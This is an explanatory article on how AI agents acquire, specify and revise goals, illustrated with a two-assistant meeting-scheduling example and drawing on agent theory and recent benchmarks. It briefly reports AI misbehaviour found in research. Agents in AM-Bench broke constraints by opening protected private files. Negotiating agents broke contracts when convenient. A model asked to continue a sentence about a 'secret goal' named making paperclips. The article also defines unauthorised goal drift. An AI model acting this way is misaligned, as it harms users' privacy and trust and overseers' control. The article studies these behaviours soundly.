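# How AI Agents Form and Revise Goals Among Other Agents

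## What is a goal, and where can the goals of interacting agents come from?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Self-driving cars and game-playing programs are examples. Many newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads a description of the situation and writes the next step, which the surrounding software turns into a web search, a calendar entry or a message. These agents interact with the people they work for, other people and, increasingly, one another.

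*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) dates the field of multi-agent systems to the 1980s. Researchers in this field built agents whose goals were explicitly listed, so anybody could inspect them. A language-model agent typically has no such list, as *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) points out, and observers have to infer its goals from its behavior. Its goals may also shift as it reads messages from other agents. Theorists have therefore long studied how interacting agents form and change their goals, but experiments on the question are fairly new.

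### Basic terms

A goal is a condition that an agent organises its choices to bring about. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it in nearly the same way, as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. They apply the word to companies, research communities and AI systems without considering whether any of these is conscious. Some goals can be completed, while others are ongoing. In Sifakis's driving examples, a car finishes parking but must avoid collisions for as long as it operates.

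An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. For example, an agent might charge its battery so that it can reach its destination. An intention is a goal or course of action that the agent has committed to. The term comes from the belief-desire-intention model, a classical design for agents. In Dignum and Dignum's summary, beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are what motivates it, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. Because desires can conflict, an agent needs to commit to some of them before it can plan.

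An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step, and training adjusts a learning agent to collect more reward. Designers write the reward function, but the trained agent may not pursue what they meant to reward.

### Two assistants and one meeting

Suppose Ana and Ben have to meet today, and the only possible times are 11:00, 13:00 and 15:00. Ana would like to meet early and Ben would like to meet late. Each has a software assistant with access to a private calendar, and each is the principal of their own assistant.

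Ana's goal can take three forms. The first is a set of acceptable futures, here the days with a meeting at one of the three times. An assistant can easily check whether it has succeeded, but the set does not rank its members. The second form is a number to maximise, for instance 3 for a meeting at 11:00, 2 for 13:00, 1 for 15:00 and 0 for no meeting. (The set is the special case in which every acceptable future scores 1 and every other future scores 0.) The third is a sentence in a prompt, the text that a language model works from, such as "Find half an hour with Ben today, the earlier the better." Ana can write that in ten seconds, but it doesn't specify how much trouble an earlier time is worth.

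Experiments often use two of these forms at once. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), the model reads its task as text, while the experimenters score it by its return, the sum of the rewards it has earned. The two forms can rank the same choices differently. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a scheduling test with a penalty of 1, 2 or 3 points for moving an existing errand. In pilot runs the models often treated these penalties as much the same, so the researchers displayed them as 1, 10 and 100 and converted them back for scoring. That made the order of the penalties plain, but it also changed the trade-offs. Moving two medium-penalty errands is worse than moving one high-penalty errand on the scoring scale (4 against 3) but far better on the scale the models saw (20 against 100).

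### When the outcome depends on everyone

When several agents interact, each agent *i* picks an action *a<sub>i</sub>*, and these actions together form a joint action (*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>n</sub>*). The outcome depends on the joint action and the state of the world, and each agent evaluates it by its own goal. An agent controls only its own actions, so it has to anticipate everyone else's.

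In the example, a meeting takes place only if both assistants enter it at the same time. If Ben's numbers mirror Ana's, the possible results look like this, with Ana's value first and Ben's second:

| | Ben's assistant enters 11:00 | Ben's assistant enters 13:00 | Ben's assistant enters 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant enters 11:00 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ana's assistant enters 13:00 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
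| Ana's assistant enters 15:00 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

*CalBench* is a larger version of the same problem. Five assistants each keep a private calendar of 16 slots, and five meetings arrive one after another, each with three participants. A meeting counts only if all three write it into the same slot and every earlier meeting still matches across calendars. Zou and colleagues tested seven models available in spring 2026, which placed between 77% and 93% of their meetings. Every generated test case has a workable schedule, so the remaining meetings failed because the assistants didn't coordinate successfully.

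The difficulty of such a problem depends a good deal on how the agents' goals relate. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. If both benefit whenever either one finds the cheese, they have a common goal. If they race to get there first, their goals are opposed, even though the grid and the cheese are the same. Ana and Ben fall in between, because both lose if no meeting happens but they disagree about the hour.

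*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) places the vast majority of real strategic interactions in the in-between case. The paper also argues that assistants that serve their users well should be expected to both compete and cooperate, much as their users do. It defines conflict as any outcome in such a setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would be better for one party and no worse for the rest. Every "0, 0" in the table is a conflict in this sense, even if it came from a simple mix-up. Machine-learning research long focused more on conflicting interests than economics did. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) reports that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers went to such work, against 2% in economics papers.

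### Five sources of a goal

An agent that interacts with other agents can get a goal by specification, inference, adoption, negotiation or emergence. All five can also change a goal the agent already has.

Specification is the simplest source of goals. Ana's assistant gets a goal when she types her sentence. If she later writes that tomorrow will do, she changes the goal in the same way.

Ana may also not say what time she wants. Her assistant sees that she has moved four afternoon meetings to the morning this month and infers that she wants an early meeting. More evidence can overturn that inference. Ana may have wanted the same thing all along, so only the assistant's estimate of what she wants has changed, but because it acts on that estimate, it will behave as though it had a new goal.

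Adoption means taking on a goal because another agent has it or asks for it. For example, Ben's assistant writes that Ben needs last month's sales figures before the meeting, and Ana's assistant starts looking for them, although Ana never mentioned them. The adopted goal adds to her assistant's work, and the assistant may drop it once Ben has found the figures himself.

Agents can settle on a shared goal by negotiating. The two assistants exchange offers and agree on 13:00, which was neither principal's first choice, and each then works to keep that slot open. If Ben's morning frees up, they can reopen the agreement. Chin and colleagues observe that large collectives routinely set their goals through negotiation and communication.

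Emergence covers goals that nobody set. If the assistants schedule for Ana and Ben for months and learn from feedback that favours quick agreement, they might come to keep 13:00 free every day, even on days when 11:00 would suit both people better. Chin and colleagues give the human example of mathematics, which as a field can be said to aim at discovering mathematical truths. The field never explicitly adopted that aim, which grew out of its history and practice. An existing goal can also change in this way, without anybody deciding to change it. Goal drift is the movement of an agent's behaviour away from its assigned goal without authorisation.

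Most goals mix these sources. The goal "Keep 13:00 open" came from a negotiation, serves the meeting Ana specified, and reflects a preference for early hours that her assistant may only have inferred. It is also an instrumental goal. If Ana cancels the meeting, her assistant has no reason to keep the slot open, and would be treating a means as an end if it did.

### Having a goal and behaving as if one had it

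A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 °C, though hardly anyone thinks it wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the stance is a practical strategy, and that adopting it implies nothing about what the system really is.

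Some philosophers accept interpretationism, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) roughly states as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that representationalists also require internal states that stand for things in the world and play the right part in producing the system's behaviour. The paper finds good evidence that language models have internal representations, but leaves open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having desires.

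Ana does not need to settle that debate, but she does need to know whether the goal she ascribes to her assistant will predict what it does in a new situation. A record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that cannot get an appointment with one person and so makes one with somebody else who is free. While the first person was available, the goals "see this person" and "have an appointment" would have led to the same bookings.

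Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a small open model from OpenAI in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square, and in one version a locked door blocked the way and the key lay elsewhere. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, which looks like pursuit of an instrumental goal. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. Something besides the assigned goal was therefore affecting its choices, and this could not be seen in the version with the door, where the model needed the key. The researchers also trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and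 the goal. This is closer to the evidence representationalists ask for, although it comes from one small model in a very simple world.

An agent can also have a stated goal and only half pursue it. Everitt and colleagues measure this by comparing the return *R* that an agent achieves with the return *R*<sub>0</sub> of random choices and the return *R*\* that it could reach by using its abilities in full:

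goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*\* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

An assistant that scores 2 where chance gives 1 and full effort would give 3 has a goal-directedness of one half. Measuring against what the agent could have done avoids mistaking a lack of ability for the lack of a goal. In tests from spring 2025, most models were reasonably good at estimating the height of a block from noisy measurements when this was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step towards building a tower. They often stopped measuring too soon. Those models are now old, but the result shows why a goal stated in a prompt is poor evidence of the goal an agent's choices serve.

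For language models, it is also unclear where a goal would be located. Goldstein and Levinstein note that training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests all shape an agent's behaviour at once, with no clear order of priority. Small changes in wording can also produce quite different behaviour. One reply they consider is that each conversation in effect creates a separate agent with its own desires. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. The choice between these replies matters in practice because they lead to different expectations about what happens when the instructions change.

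In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) attribute the goals that users encounter to a character, the Assistant. They compare a language model to an author who can write many characters, and they say later training refines this one. They describe an experiment in which someone started a Claude model's private reasoning with words about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is the stock goal of rogue machines in writing about AI, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that training rewarded it. They think the model supplied a secret that would suit an AI character. They are unsure whether the model has any goals of its own apart from the character's.

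When an agent works with other agents, it matters which of these sources a goal comes from. A tendency learned in training appears in every conversation, whereas Ana's instruction has an effect only where her assistant can still read it. Messages from other agents are a third influence. The model receives them in the same sequence of text as her instruction, even when labels mark who wrote what. Suppose Ben's assistant writes that Ana has already accepted 15:00. Her assistant might keep looking for an early slot, or it might treat 15:00 as settled and start clearing the afternoon. If Ana later finds the meeting at 15:00, she can't tell from the calendar entry alone whether her assistant argued for 11:00 and lost or stopped trying after reading the message.

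## How are goals specified, and what is left implicit?

Most people now give an agent its goal the way Ana does, in a sentence or two of ordinary language. Designers also use reward functions, formulas in temporal logic (a logic for statements about the order of events) and goal models (diagrams software engineers draw when planning a system). Each of these would express Ana's request differently and leave out part of it.

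### Four ways to write a goal down

A reward function expresses trade-offs well. Suppose Ana's assistant still scores 3 for 11:00 and 2 for 13:00, and loses half a point for each of her errands it moves. If 13:00 is free, moving one errand to get 11:00 is worth it (2.5 against 2), but moving three is not (1.5 against 2).

Most reward functions score each step separately, based only on the current situation and the action, and then add up the scores. This makes it hard to reward steps for fitting together. Suppose the assistant must book a room and then send Ben an invitation for the same hour, and 11:00 and 13:00 are equally good. The rewards for booking the room are *r*<sub>11</sub> and *r*<sub>13</sub>, and the rewards for the invitation are *s*<sub>11</sub> and *s*<sub>13</sub>. The designer needs both matching plans to score higher than both mismatched ones. But the two matching plans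 have a total score of *r*<sub>11</sub> + *s*<sub>11</sub> + *r*<sub>13</sub> + *s*<sub>13</sub>, and so do the two mismatched plans, so no choice of numbers will work. The usual fix is to count the room booking as part of the situation when the assistant writes the invitation, but this requires the designer to know in advance which past steps will matter.

Temporal logic handles such conditions directly. It adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so part of Ana's goal becomes "eventually *meeting*, and always not *double-booked*". If she wants to approve the slot first, the designer adds "not *accept* until *approve*". Such formulas can be stricter than their writers expect. Under the standard definition of "until", Ana has to approve at some point, so if she never answers, the assistant has failed even though it accepted nothing. (A weaker version of the operator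 removes this demand.)

The main attraction of writing goals as logical formulas is that software can automatically check a system's behaviour against them. *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos) gives an example: a scheduling system should never try to pick a time before it has collected the constraints of all important participants. However, a standard formula is either true or false of a given run, so, like a set of acceptable futures, it can't express "the earlier the better" or rank the possible failures. Some extensions of the logic add numbers to do this, but somebody has to choose them.

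Goal models show whose goal each task serves. Banihashemi and colleagues use a language from the iStar family to model meeting scheduling, long a standard example in requirements engineering. In their diagram, a person who wants a meeting must achieve two subgoals, settling the meeting's parameters and getting it scheduled. The person delegates the scheduling to an organiser, which is a conventional program. The organiser can collect people's constraints by email or through a Doodle poll, and either is enough. It delegates reading the emails to a language model and choosing the time to a constraint solver, a program that searches for a slot that satisfies explicit conditions.

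Banihashemi and colleagues accept that a modern language model could perhaps do the whole job alone, but they worry that nobody could then explain its choices or be sure that it hadn't ignored an important participant. In their design, an engineer can trace every task back to somebody's goal, which a reward function or a formula does not allow. The diagram distinguishes a slot that breaks a constraint from one that only goes against a preference, but it puts no number on the preference. It describes the language model only by the conditions for calling it and the format of its answer. The design is so far a proposal worked out on one example.

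A prompt can combine preferences, rules, and goals. Ana can write that earlier is better, that the assistant must ask before accepting, that she wants to see Ben before his budget call, and that it shouldn't push if he sounds busy. She would struggle to turn the last of these into a formula or a reward. But her words have no fixed meaning, so her assistant has to decide what counts as sounding busy, and another model might decide differently.

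### Dividing a group's objective among agents

When several agents serve one objective, the designer also has to decide what each should pursue. Suppose two agents can each visit one of two sites. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 6, and each site counts only once, even if both agents visit it. The table compares four ways to reward the agents.

| Where the agents go | Group total | Each earns its site's value | Agents at a site share its value | Each earns the group total | Each earns the difference it makes |
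|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 10 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| One to A, one to B | 16 | 10, 6 | 10, 6 | 16, 16 | 10, 6 |
| Both to B | 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |

If each agent earns the value of the site it visits, A always pays more than B. Both go to A, and the group gets 10 when it could have had 16. The last column uses the difference reward, which *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* applies to crowded roads and beaches among other cases. For agent *i* it is

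*D<sub>i</sub>* = *G*(all) − *G*(all without *i*)

where *G* is the group total. With one agent already at A, the second adds nothing by joining it (10 − 10 = 0) but adds 6 by going to B (16 − 10 = 6). It goes to B, and the total is 16.

Sharing also works with these numbers, because half of A is worth less than all of B. But if B were worth only 4, both agents would stay at A for 5 each, and the group would get 10 instead of a possible 14. The difference reward would still give the second agent more at B (4) than at A (0).

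Subtracting *G*(all without *i*) from the group total works because that term stays the same whatever agent *i* does, so when the agent changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the group total. *COSAC* (2026) calls a reward "factored" if, with everyone else's actions held fixed, a change in the agent's action improves its own reward exactly when it improves the team's. Giving every agent the group total as its reward also has this property, but in a large group an agent can hardly tell what its own action contributed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes 168 agents spread over seven nights, where computing the shared reward also requires central communication about all seven. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that subtracting what would have happened without the agent removes some of the noise that the other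 agents create. However, *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that in some settings designers can only estimate what would have happened.

The difference reward also doesn't specify which agent should go where. Two agents at A both earn 0, and if both switch to B at the same time, they earn 0 again.

The difference reward helps even less for Ana and Ben. If the designer defines the group total as the sum of their values for the meeting, that total is 4 at 11:00, 13:00 and 15:00. The meeting can't happen without both assistants taking part, so each assistant's difference reward is 4 − 0 = 4, the same as the group total. This gives them a reason to agree on a time but no reason to prefer any of the three. Somebody has to decide how much Ana's wishes count against Ben's before the designer can divide the objective.

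### Incomplete contracts

All these methods depend on the designer knowing what to write down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer's problem to drafting a contract. A buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. Neither side intends the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the contract covers neither case.

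Economists call a contract complete if it sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons people can't or don't write such contracts, and most of these reasons also apply to reward functions. People fail to foresee every situation, and covering the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Courts can't verify some conditions, much as engineers don't know how to build some rewards. People may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to cover every possible input and output.

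Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function has no term for vases. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, although her contract has no term for vases either. Law and custom in effect add one, since she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

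A fixed rule against breaking vases would not replace this knowledge. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody will care about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think an agent must be able to predict what a community would judge wrong in each case. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will draw on such outside norms.

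They also draw a warning from research on employment. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, a designer who can't write a reliable reward for considerate driving may need to weaken the reward for speed.

The analogy has limits, some of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise. A worker has her own interests from the start and can bargain over her terms, while an AI agent gets its goal from its designer and would seem to need no incentive to pursue it. They answer that a conflict of interest still arises when the reward function differs from what people want.

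Penalties are harder to carry over to AI agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that this is true of fines and dismissals, and suggest building agents that treat a predicted judgment of wrongdoing as a loss, somewhat as people feel guilt. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that developers typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, which leaves no agent to punish. There is some evidence that the lack of penalties matters. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts but left out contingencies they could have put into words, and later broke the contracts when it was convenient. The paper suggests that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives.

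Ignorance of the norms is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2018. The robot in the example had learned only to move boxes, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, which reflects norms such as not breaking vases. Such a model could fill in many of the missing clauses, and several experiments have measured how often it does.

### What agents do with incomplete instructions

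*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 practical computer tasks, such as scheduling meetings and repairing software, with seven versions of each. One version is complete, and each of the others makes the goal, the context (such as which sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) either ambiguous or missing. The study tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and the text it reads), with three runs of every combination, for a total of 20,160 runs.

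They scored every run against the complete version of the task. In the table, "completed" means the agent did the work, "complied" means it broke no constraint, and "succeeded" means both.

| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
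| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was unclear. With unclear constraints, they finished about as often as before but did something forbidden along the way. A user would find this second kind of failure harder to notice because the finished work looks fine.

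The zero in the last row is partly due to the test's design. In one scheduling task, the complete instructions forbid the agent to open certain protected files, and the tool descriptions warn that they contain private data. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." A conscientious human assistant might well have opened the files too. The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test because it still bans clearly secret material, although its tool descriptions present the same files as part of the submission process. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents complied in fewer than half of the runs.

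Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. Wherever an agent had asked for information, they substituted the same system's average result with complete instructions. Success with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%, but with missing constraints only to 3.2%. An agent can tell when it lacks a goal, but if Ana forgets to mention that her lunch hour is private, her assistant sees a free slot at 13:00 and has no reason to ask.

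In an earlier experiment, *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model reduce 500 descriptions of software problems to vague summaries, then let coding agents question a simulated user who had the full text. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full descriptions. Unless told to ask, the models almost never did. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but low rates of asking persist in newer systems. When Huang and colleagues gave agents incomplete instructions, the agents in three of the four harnesses asked in only about one run in ten.

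An agent can sometimes find an unstated requirement by checking its environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone to test this. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. The unstated requirements are to switch the sound to mono, so that both people hear everything, and to correct a balance setting that favours one ear. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. Agents often failed because they acted without first checking settings or calendars. The results don't show how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user for clarification.

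Ana could try to prevent all this by writing longer prompts. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. This was more common for format requirements (70.7%) than for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. But stating more requirements made the models up to 19% worse at following them.

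The models in that study are old, and newer ones may handle long lists better, but its finding about model updates is likely to hold for longer. After GPT-4o was updated between May and August 2024, it was 48% less likely to meet an unstated requirement that its answers be easy to skim. The customs that fill gaps in human contracts are public and usually change slowly, whereas a model's defaults can change in an update that its users never hear about. A prompt that relied on the old defaults will then produce different output.

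### Keeping goals in a shared record

Another option is to store the goal outside the prompt, where people and agents can both consult it. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) proposes this, mainly for office work, where an AI system often sees a person's documents and messages but not the reasons behind them.

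Their record covers seven questions about each goal: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. For Ana's meeting, the "what" is half an hour with Ben and the "when" is today. The "why" links the meeting to a broader goal, such as agreeing on a budget by Thursday, and the "how" links it to smaller ones, like finding a slot. These links form a graph. Each entry also shows whether the goal is still active, how it has changed, and whether Ana wrote it or the system inferred it. If Ben cancels, an assistant that can look up the "why" might suggest settling the budget by email, while one with only Ana's original sentence would probably keep looking for a free half-hour.

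The graph resembles an iStar model, but engineers draw an iStar model mainly to design a system, whereas Molinaro and colleagues want a record that changes while people work. An assistant would retrieve only the part of the graph relevant to a request, and would show its assumptions when a stored goal materially changed its plan.

Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge several problems with systems that infer goals. Such a system has to work from what people have already done, which may be a poor guide to what they want next. Its inferences are hard to check because people's own accounts of their goals are incomplete and change. Its record of goals goes out of date quickly, but asking users to confirm every change would be a burden. Exploratory work such as research may need goals that stay vague. Molinaro and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which people were more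 likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals that were equally relevant and better formulated.

Privacy may be the hardest of these problems. Ana's manager could also read the record that helps her assistant understand her work, and an employer could use it to monitor her or to decide what she ought to be pursuing. Molinaro and colleagues want to limit who can see each goal, and would not give an inferred goal the same status as one its owner has endorsed. Their paper reports no trial of the idea, so it's unclear whether the benefits would justify the work of maintaining the record. They call the goal layer "infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to alignment itself" because even a perfect record would not make an agent follow it.

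## When should an agent keep, drop or replace a goal?

Suppose Ana's assistant has chosen 11:00 for a meeting with Ben and then learns that he is busy all morning. It should give up on 11:00, but probably not on the meeting. If it learns instead that Ben has a slight cold, it should keep the plan, ideally without spending much time reconsidering it. Researchers have been turning such judgments into rules since the 1980s, mostly within the belief-desire-intention model.

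### Why commitment helps

A real agent can't compare every course of action before every step, as an ideal agent would, because comparing takes time and the world changes in the meantime. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on intention revision, credits the philosopher Michael Bratman with the standard answer, that intentions reduce how much an agent has to think. Once Ana's assistant intends to book 11:00, it has a definite problem to work on (finding a room and sending an invitation), and it can ignore any option that clashes, such as a phone call at 11:00. It can also leave the details until it needs them, so it wastes less effort planning for circumstances that never arise.

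An agent loses these benefits if it reconsiders its decision with every new message, but if it never reconsiders, it will still be trying to book 11:00 after Ben has left town. Bratman therefore thought that agents should be reluctant to reconsider their intentions but still able to drop them. Later theories differ mainly on what counts as a reason to drop one.

### Rules for dropping an intention

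*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gave the first formal treatment of such agents. It defines intention in terms of persistent goals. An agent has *p* as a persistent goal if it believes that *p* is not yet true, has chosen a future in which *p* becomes true, and will keep the goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

Cohen and Levesque call this kind of commitment fanatical. If Ana and Ben settle everything by phone, a fanatical assistant goes on arranging their meeting because it hasn't happened and is still possible. A relativised commitment avoids this by adding a reason for the goal, such as "Ana needs the meeting". The agent may drop the goal when it believes the reason no longer holds. The reason can also be another agent's intention, which gave Cohen and Levesque a first account of commitments between agents.

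Leask reports several objections by the logician Munindar Singh. One is that the definition implies a competent agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, but an agent can keep trying to do something possible forever and never manage it. Singh thought the problems arose because the definition combined what an intention is with when an agent should revise it.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, keep the two apart. They treat intention as a basic attitude, alongside belief and goal, and add a separate rule for how long it lasts. In simplified form, their three rules for an agent that intends *p* are:

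- Blind commitment: INTEND(*p*) until BEL(*p*)
- Single-minded commitment: INTEND(*p*) until BEL(*p*) or not BEL(*p* is still possible)
- Open-minded commitment: INTEND(*p*) until BEL(*p*) or not GOAL(*p*)

The table applies them to an assistant that intends Ana and Ben to meet today.

| What has happened | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting has taken place | drops it | drops it | drops it |
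| Ben is on a long flight | keeps it | drops it | drops it |
| The assistant no longer has the meeting as a goal, because Ana has lost interest | keeps it | keeps it | drops it |

Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that whatever it intends is possible. A blindly committed assistant can't drop the meeting, so under these axioms it can never come to believe that Ben's flight rules the meeting out. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent holds an intention forever, and from this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. That belief may be false, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success for an agent that can be wrong.

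Rao and Georgeff were dissatisfied with this theorem, partly because it holds whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions. They prove a more useful one, that a single-minded agent will achieve what it intends if it performs only intended actions, its beliefs are true, and it keeps believing the goal is within reach as it acts. They consider this last condition reasonable in a world free of surprises, but an agent that has to deal with other agents should expect surprises.

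A designer can also mix the rules. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an assistant would drop the meeting if Ana lost interest, but once it had decided to go through Ben's assistant, it wouldn't keep reconsidering whether to phone Ben directly.

These rules apply only to what the agent intends, so the theory must not count expected side effects as intentions. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts, but their logic doesn't require her to intend the pain. Similarly, Ana's assistant may have to move an errand to free 11:00, but if the errand turns out not to be in the way, the assistant isn't committed to moving it.

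### How often to reconsider

The rules above don't specify how often an agent should check whether one of their conditions holds. To study this, Pollack and Ringuette built the simulated grid described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), where an agent earns points by bringing tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear as the agent works, at rates the experimenter controls. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment.

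Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often agents should reconsider their plans in a simplified Tileworld. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Broadly, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner when a hole disappeared or a better one appeared. According to Leask, agents that dropped impossible intentions at once beat blindly committed ones in most conditions. The most effective strategy was to reconsider only in response to certain kinds of change.

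In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the study in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. The experiment ran 7,854 trials, 51 for each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage first grew as the world sped up, since there were more distractions to ignore and less time to think about them. Beyond a certain speed the advantage shrank, because agents were completing a smaller share of the available tasks and so each missed opportunity mattered more.

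Pollack's results favour commitment more than Kinny and Georgeff's do, perhaps partly because Pollack's form of commitment is less rigid. It screens out options that conflict with the current plan unless they are important enough. Both studies support ignoring most news while staying alert to a few kinds of event. For Ana's assistant, one such event would be a message that Ben is unavailable.

An agent could instead work out each time whether reconsidering is worthwhile. Leask describes a model by Russell and Wefald in which an agent deliberates only when it expects the improvement in its plans to outweigh the harm from the delay. Schut and Wooldridge built agents on this principle and found that the agents reconsidered more often in faster-changing worlds, without anyone setting a fixed level of caution. Predicting the benefit of deliberating can take almost as long as deliberating, so Russell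 and Wefald use rough probabilities, and Schut and colleagues later had their agents calculate a policy in advance. Agents with the precalculated policy acted more effectively but used more resources overall.

### Goals that wait and goals that replace them

Many agent programs keep track of several goals by giving each one a state. An adopted goal is on the agent's list, and it becomes active when the agent starts working on it. A suspended goal stays on the list while the agent does something else. A dropped goal is removed from the list. While Ana's assistant waits for Ben's reply, it can suspend the meeting goal and work on her expenses, then reactivate the meeting goal when the reply arrives. Without suspension, it would have to either sit idle or forget what it was waiting for.

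Leask illustrates these decisions with a Mars rover that collects rocks and puts them in a bin. On its way to one rock, the rover notices another. Before adopting the goal of collecting it, the rover has to check that it can reach the rock and has room for it, and it may have to give up a different rock. The new rock turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder, so the rover drops that goal as impossible. Later, its wheels slip at the bin and one rock falls in by accident. The rover should drop the goal of depositing this rock because the goal has been achieved, even though the plan failed. Another rock lands on the ground. The plan has failed here too, but the rover should keep the goal and pick the rock up, whereas an agent that treated every failed plan as a failed goal would leave it there.

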